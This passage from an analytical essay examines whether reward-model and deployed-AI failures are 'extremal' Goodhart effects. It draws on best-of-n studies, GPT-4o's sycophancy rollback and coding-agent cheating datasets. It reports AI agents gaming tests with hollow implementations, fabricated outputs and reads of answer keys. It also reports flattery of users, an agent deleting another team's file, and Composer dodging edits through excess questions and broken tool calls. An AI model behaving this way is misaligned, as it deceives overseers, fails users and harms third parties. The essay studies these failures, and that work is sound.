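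The wrong programs that scored highest looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and include a description of it. They were less likely to contain examples or tests. These are only correlations, and Gui and colleagues don't claim any of the features caused the high scores.

A reward model that does harm from the second draw already ranks ordinary programs badly, so most of these failures are not cases of a proxy that works in the ordinary range and breaks at the extremes. Together with the math results, this suggests that existing reward models seldom have a clear extremal failure at the values of n that Gui and colleagues tested. Gao and colleagues used far more draws and some much smaller proxies.

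### Capping the number of draws

Gui and colleagues used tail excess to choose n. They split the prompts in half and calculated tail excess on one half. If it was negative, they chose whichever n up to 32 gave the best results on that half. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then tested the choice on the other half and repeated the process with the halves swapped, so they never tested an n on the same prompts they had used to choose it.

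Compared with always using n = 32, the cap raised correctness by an average of 0.092 in the six pairings with negative tail excess. Over all 65 pairings, the average gain was 0.0085, nearly all of it from those six. A softer rule, which picks an answer at random but favors high ranks, gained 0.092 in the six pairings and 0.0068 over all 65. The difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

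Tail excess also predicted very well where a cap would help. Of the 130 tests (two per pairing), nine showed a clear benefit. When one of these nine was paired with one of the others, using tail excess to pick the one with the clear benefit gave the right answer 98.3% of the time. Rank accuracy, a standard measure that covers all answers and not just the top ones, gave the right answer 97.2% of the time, and the data don't show which measure predicts better.

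A short calculation helps to explain this. If a share p of the answers to a prompt are right and the reward model has rank accuracy A, best-of-2 succeeds with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)A,

which exceeds p only if A is above one half. In the table, the four models with a rank accuracy below 0.5 are exactly the ones whose best n is 1, and the other two are barely above it. All six were bad at ranking in general, so a general measure was enough to catch them.

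Rank accuracy would miss a reward model that is good overall and bad only at the top, like the one in the simulation, where rank accuracy was 83%. No such model appeared among the 65 pairings. Tail excess has a theoretical advantage because it also indicates which values of n are at risk, but the evidence from real reward models doesn't yet show that it predicts trouble better than rank accuracy does.

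### Why the shape of the scores is not enough

Tail excess requires someone to check the answers. It would be much cheaper to detect danger from the scores alone, and Hsu and colleagues try to do this in Best-of-Tails. Their method rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and applies a version of the Hill estimator to the distances between the top scores and 1. The result, κ, is large when many answers crowd near the maximum, and the method is then more cautious. It sets

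α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is an adjustable constant, and picks an answer at random, giving an answer with score r the weight

[1 + (α − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes e^(r/λ), and at α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ. With λ = 0.1, the first formula makes an answer that scores 1 about 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5, while the second makes it only about 1.8 times as likely.

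Hsu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions in math and chemistry, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. As the number of draws n grew, accuracy under best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while a more cautious method that always used α = 2 stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails peaked higher than the cautious method and largely avoided the decline seen with best-of-n. The results were similar when a separate reward model judged answers to general requests. Hsu and colleagues warn that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 draws and can be wrong when the scores form several clusters.

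These results are useful, but Best-of-Tails can't determine whether the top answers are good. Suppose that half of all answers are right. A reward model that scores every right answer above every wrong one can produce exactly the same set of scores as a model that does the reverse, so Best-of-Tails would apply the same caution to both. The difference between them is how common high scores are among right answers compared with wrong ones, and the overall distribution of scores doesn't reveal that ratio. Stretching the scores while keeping their order can also make the tail heavier without changing which answer best-of-n picks.

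Measurements support this argument. Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a cap would help, and their predictions did worse than guessing. Starling 7B's scores on ordinary text looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, but selecting programs with the model was much worse than picking them at random.

A method without labels therefore has to assume something about which answers are right. Yano and colleagues do this openly. They fit two normal distributions to the scores, treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stop sampling at roughly

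n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

if the wrong answers have the wider spread. Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, with c for correct and w for wrong. This is reasonable for a reward model that works in the ordinary range. For one like Starling on MBPP+, which usually prefers the wrong program, the method could label the two groups the wrong way round.

### What a finite sample can certify

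Gui and colleagues prove that for any pool size and any margin of error, two reward models can give best-of-n results within that margin of each other at every n up to the pool size, even though one of them loses all the benefit of selection at larger n. Checking a pool of 256 answers per prompt is therefore not enough to establish how a reward model will behave at n = 1,000, because a flaw too rare to matter in 256 draws can still determine the result at a larger n.

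Reinforcement learning makes a reward model's extreme scores harder to check, because the trained model may often give answers that the original model would almost never give. Even switching between ordinary language models can reverse the result. On MBPP+, Eurus-RM-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 for programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who checks a reward model on one model's answers would have to check it again on another's, and again as training changes the answers.

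## Reports from deployed systems: which failures are extremal

A company that runs a chatbot or a coding agent has complaints, usage figures and its own tests, but no gold reward to plot against optimization strength. When something goes wrong, it publishes, at best, a description of what the system started doing. A reader can judge whether the failure was extremal by asking whether the system did more of something that had helped or changed the measurement without doing the work.

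A violinist who practises twelve hours a day is overdoing something that helped in smaller amounts, and would play better after halving the hours. This is an extremal failure of a causal proxy. A student who invents hours in a practice diary is manipulating the measurement. That is not an extremal failure, because invented hours don't improve playing in any amount and mislead the academy even under weak optimization.

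Some behaviours fit neither description. For example, a stock phrase that graders happen to like doesn't contribute to the target or interfere with the grading, so it is a spurious feature. The test also needs evidence about the target at two levels of the behaviour, and published accounts often cover only the level that caused the problem.

### GPT-4o and user approval

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

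OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

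The tests before launch mostly looked good. OpenAI ran the model on its evaluation datasets and then gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

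Part of this fits an extremal reading. Some encouragement helps a nervous beginner, but too much hides the faults the beginner needs to hear about. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days before the longer account, that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects, and that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users in the trial also seem to have kept approving of the answers as they got worse, which resembles overoptimization.

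But the main change OpenAI describes is to the mix of rewards. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy stayed the same while optimization grew stronger. Here OpenAI switched to a proxy that gave less influence to whatever had restrained flattery. This could have produced the same result even if OpenAI had optimized the new mix no harder than the old one, much as an optimizer sacrifices attributes that its proxy omits.

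There is also little evidence that rewarding user approval less strongly had helped. OpenAI presumably judged the separate changes with the same kinds of test that later missed the sycophancy. Its two statements also leave it unclear whether user approval had been rewarded less strongly before. In the earlier statement, OpenAI says it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, but in the later one it calls this feedback an additional reward signal in the update. If earlier models had learned from smaller amounts of the same feedback, the update strengthened an existing signal, which would favor the extremal reading. If the signal was new, nobody had observed a weaker version of it in a released model.

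The extremal reading is therefore plausible for warmth and encouragement, but weak for the rest. Urging someone into an impulsive decision, for example, doesn't usually help even in small amounts. OpenAI could test this by training the same update with the approval signal at zero, a quarter, half and all of its final weight, keeping everything else unchanged, and grading each version for honesty and for how satisfied users are weeks later. If the grades rose and then fell as the weight increased, that would be good evidence that the approval signal had helped up to a point.

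### Coding agents that pass the tests

Developers often score coding agents by running automated tests on the agents' code. Working code usually passes, so a pass is a downstream proxy for working code.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which agents passed a task's checks without doing the task as intended. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added an instruction to look for ways around the checks. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more thorough round on 395 promising tasks, they confirmed that 331 could be exploited this way. The dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In 2,243 of these (62%), the agent wrote a hollow implementation, a program that passes the tests but contains no real logic.

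In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model to detect these exploits. They classify the hollow implementations as extremal Goodhart failures because the agents satisfied the proxy "to the point of pathology". They label whole categories of exploit, and propose labelling individual runs as future work. The table compares their labels with the answers to the question "Did the agent do more of something helpful?"

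| Exploit | Runs | What the agent did | Label by Belenky and colleagues | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passed with no real logic | Extremal | Manipulation |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Fabricated the expected output | Extremal | Manipulation |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Met the letter of the task but not its intent | Causal | Depends on the task |
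| Structural extraction | 529 | Read the checking code or the answers | Adversarial | Manipulation |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Used a trivial method that happened to pass | None given | Possibly extremal |

The extremal label doesn't fit the hollow implementations. An empty program doesn't have too much of anything that makes programs work. The proxy didn't reach an extreme value either, because a hollow program gets the same pass as a real one. Belenky and colleagues define the extremal variant by a threshold beyond which more optimization does harm, and the data show no such threshold. Bercovich and colleagues told the agents to look for a way around the checks and did not vary how hard the agents optimized.

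The extremal label would be too broad to help in choosing a remedy if it covered hollow programs. One could argue that it does cover them, because passing tests indicates working code only among programs that someone wrote in order to work, and Manheim and Garrabrant might count a program outside that range as a change of regime. But the same reading would also cover an agent that replaced the checking program, and nearly any other exploit the designer had not foreseen. Hidden tests and protected files make manipulation harder, but they would do nothing about an agent that carries a useful habit too far.

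The categories also overlap. The counts for all eleven add up to 6,447, so the average exploit belongs to about 1.8 of them. Under these labels, a single exploit, such as reading the answers and then printing them, could count as both adversarial and extremal.

Belenky and colleagues describe a better example of an extremal failure, though they call it regressional. A user asks for fast code and gets code that is fast but impossible to maintain. Speed is a real merit in a program, and the harm comes from pursuing it at the expense of maintainability, so the case meets the test for an extremal failure. In the dataset itself, algorithmic simplification comes closest, since simpler code is often better, but the agents were following an instruction to find shortcuts.

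Such borderline cases may be harder to catch. Bercovich and colleagues had a language model rate how suspicious each run looked, then rewrote the agents' reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking. Detection got worse overall, most of all for algorithmic simplification and constraint loopholes, the exploits that most resemble legitimate work.

A failure that appears only late in training can still be manipulation. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly on tasks where the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and tests determined the reward. As the model became more adept, it began to find workarounds. Stronger optimization made it able to find them, but a workaround that skips the rebuilding would have been just as useless earlier in training.

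### How often current models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports other results from this test, including the two highest rates among the 20 models tested.

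| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The intervals for individual models are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far larger.

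A cheating rate does not identify a mechanism because it combines different kinds of failure. According to Faisal, the test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Deleting files was the right kind of work taken too far, whereas tampering with a scorer is never the right kind of work.

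A higher rate of cheating also doesn't imply stronger optimization, because seeing an example can be enough to change the rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

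Counts of cheating can also miss extremal failures. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts behaviour as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or takes a prohibited action. An assistant that is too agreeable, too thorough or too cautious may do neither.

### Too many questions and too many goblins

A clearer extremal case comes from Cursor's earlier work on Composer. The company turns interactions with real users into rewards and, according to the developer news site daily.dev, ships a newly trained version every five hours. Part of the reward depends on Composer's edits to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write.

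Cursor wants its model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But Cursor says that because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses", the same straight-line pattern found in academic work. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits falls steeply.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 requests are ambiguous, and that asking a question saves the user ten minutes on each ambiguous request but wastes three minutes on each of the others. If the model asks about the most ambiguous requests first, the net time saved rises to 200 minutes at 20 questions, falls to zero at about 87, and becomes a loss of 40 minutes at 100. A reward that favors every additional question pushes the model to 100.

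Composer exploited a gap in the reward to avoid a penalty, which sounds like manipulation, but it did so by asking questions, which helps users in moderation. The same training process also taught Composer to avoid negative rewards by sending broken tool calls (malformed requests to run a tool), which are never useful. Cursor started counting broken tool calls as failures. Treating every question as a failure would have removed the useful ones too, so Cursor instead adjusted the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

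The training did help in other ways. daily.dev reports that users kept Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the first figure would be a poor way to detect excessive caution, because a model that attempts only easy edits could raise the proportion that users keep while doing less of their work. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often the model made any edits.

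OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. It traced much of this to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI compared training outputs with and without words like "goblin" and found that one reward signal scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than otherwise similar ones.

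OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and the mentions increased again in that model even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's view that a single goblin "could be harmless, even charming". If one goblin makes an answer more enjoyable but the fiftieth irritates the same reader, the failure is extremal. A reward model that grades one answer at a time would have trouble detecting it, because the harm depends on how many goblins the reader has already seen. But "harmless" is a weaker claim than "helpful", and the figures measure how often goblins appeared, not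 whether readers liked them. They show the habit growing, shrinking and growing again, but they don't establish that it was ever useful, so a spurious feature explains them at least as well as an extremal failure does.

### The missing comparison with weaker optimization

Collections of user complaints cover many more cases in much less detail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, labelling 43.4% as overeagerness, 6.0% as reward hacking, 2.4% as metric spoofing and 1.2% as test tampering.

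Overeagerness seems to be an excess of initiative, which people want from agents in moderation. The figures show far more excess than manipulation, but this may be partly because users more easily notice an agent that rewrites files they didn't mention than one that fakes a test result. The reports also omit the number of tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Field reports are better evidence of how much harm failures do. In this collection, 618 reports describe damage that was costly to repair and 121 describe irreversible or critical harm. The GPT-4o update reached a product that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. An experiment with a gold reward model cannot show that a failure matters to that many people, or that it can get past a large company's tests.

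These reports don't include evidence of how the same system would have done with weaker optimization. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could compare it with the model it had replaced, but the two differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't establish whether half as much weight on user approval would have produced a better model than either.

Cursor is in a better position to find out, because it produces a new version every five hours and so has a long series of models to compare. It could give a sample of them the same requests, have programmers judge the finished work, and plot the results against how often each version asked a question. If quality rose and then fell as questions became more common, that would be strong evidence of an extremal failure. Using the same requests would also separate changes in the model from changes in what users asked.
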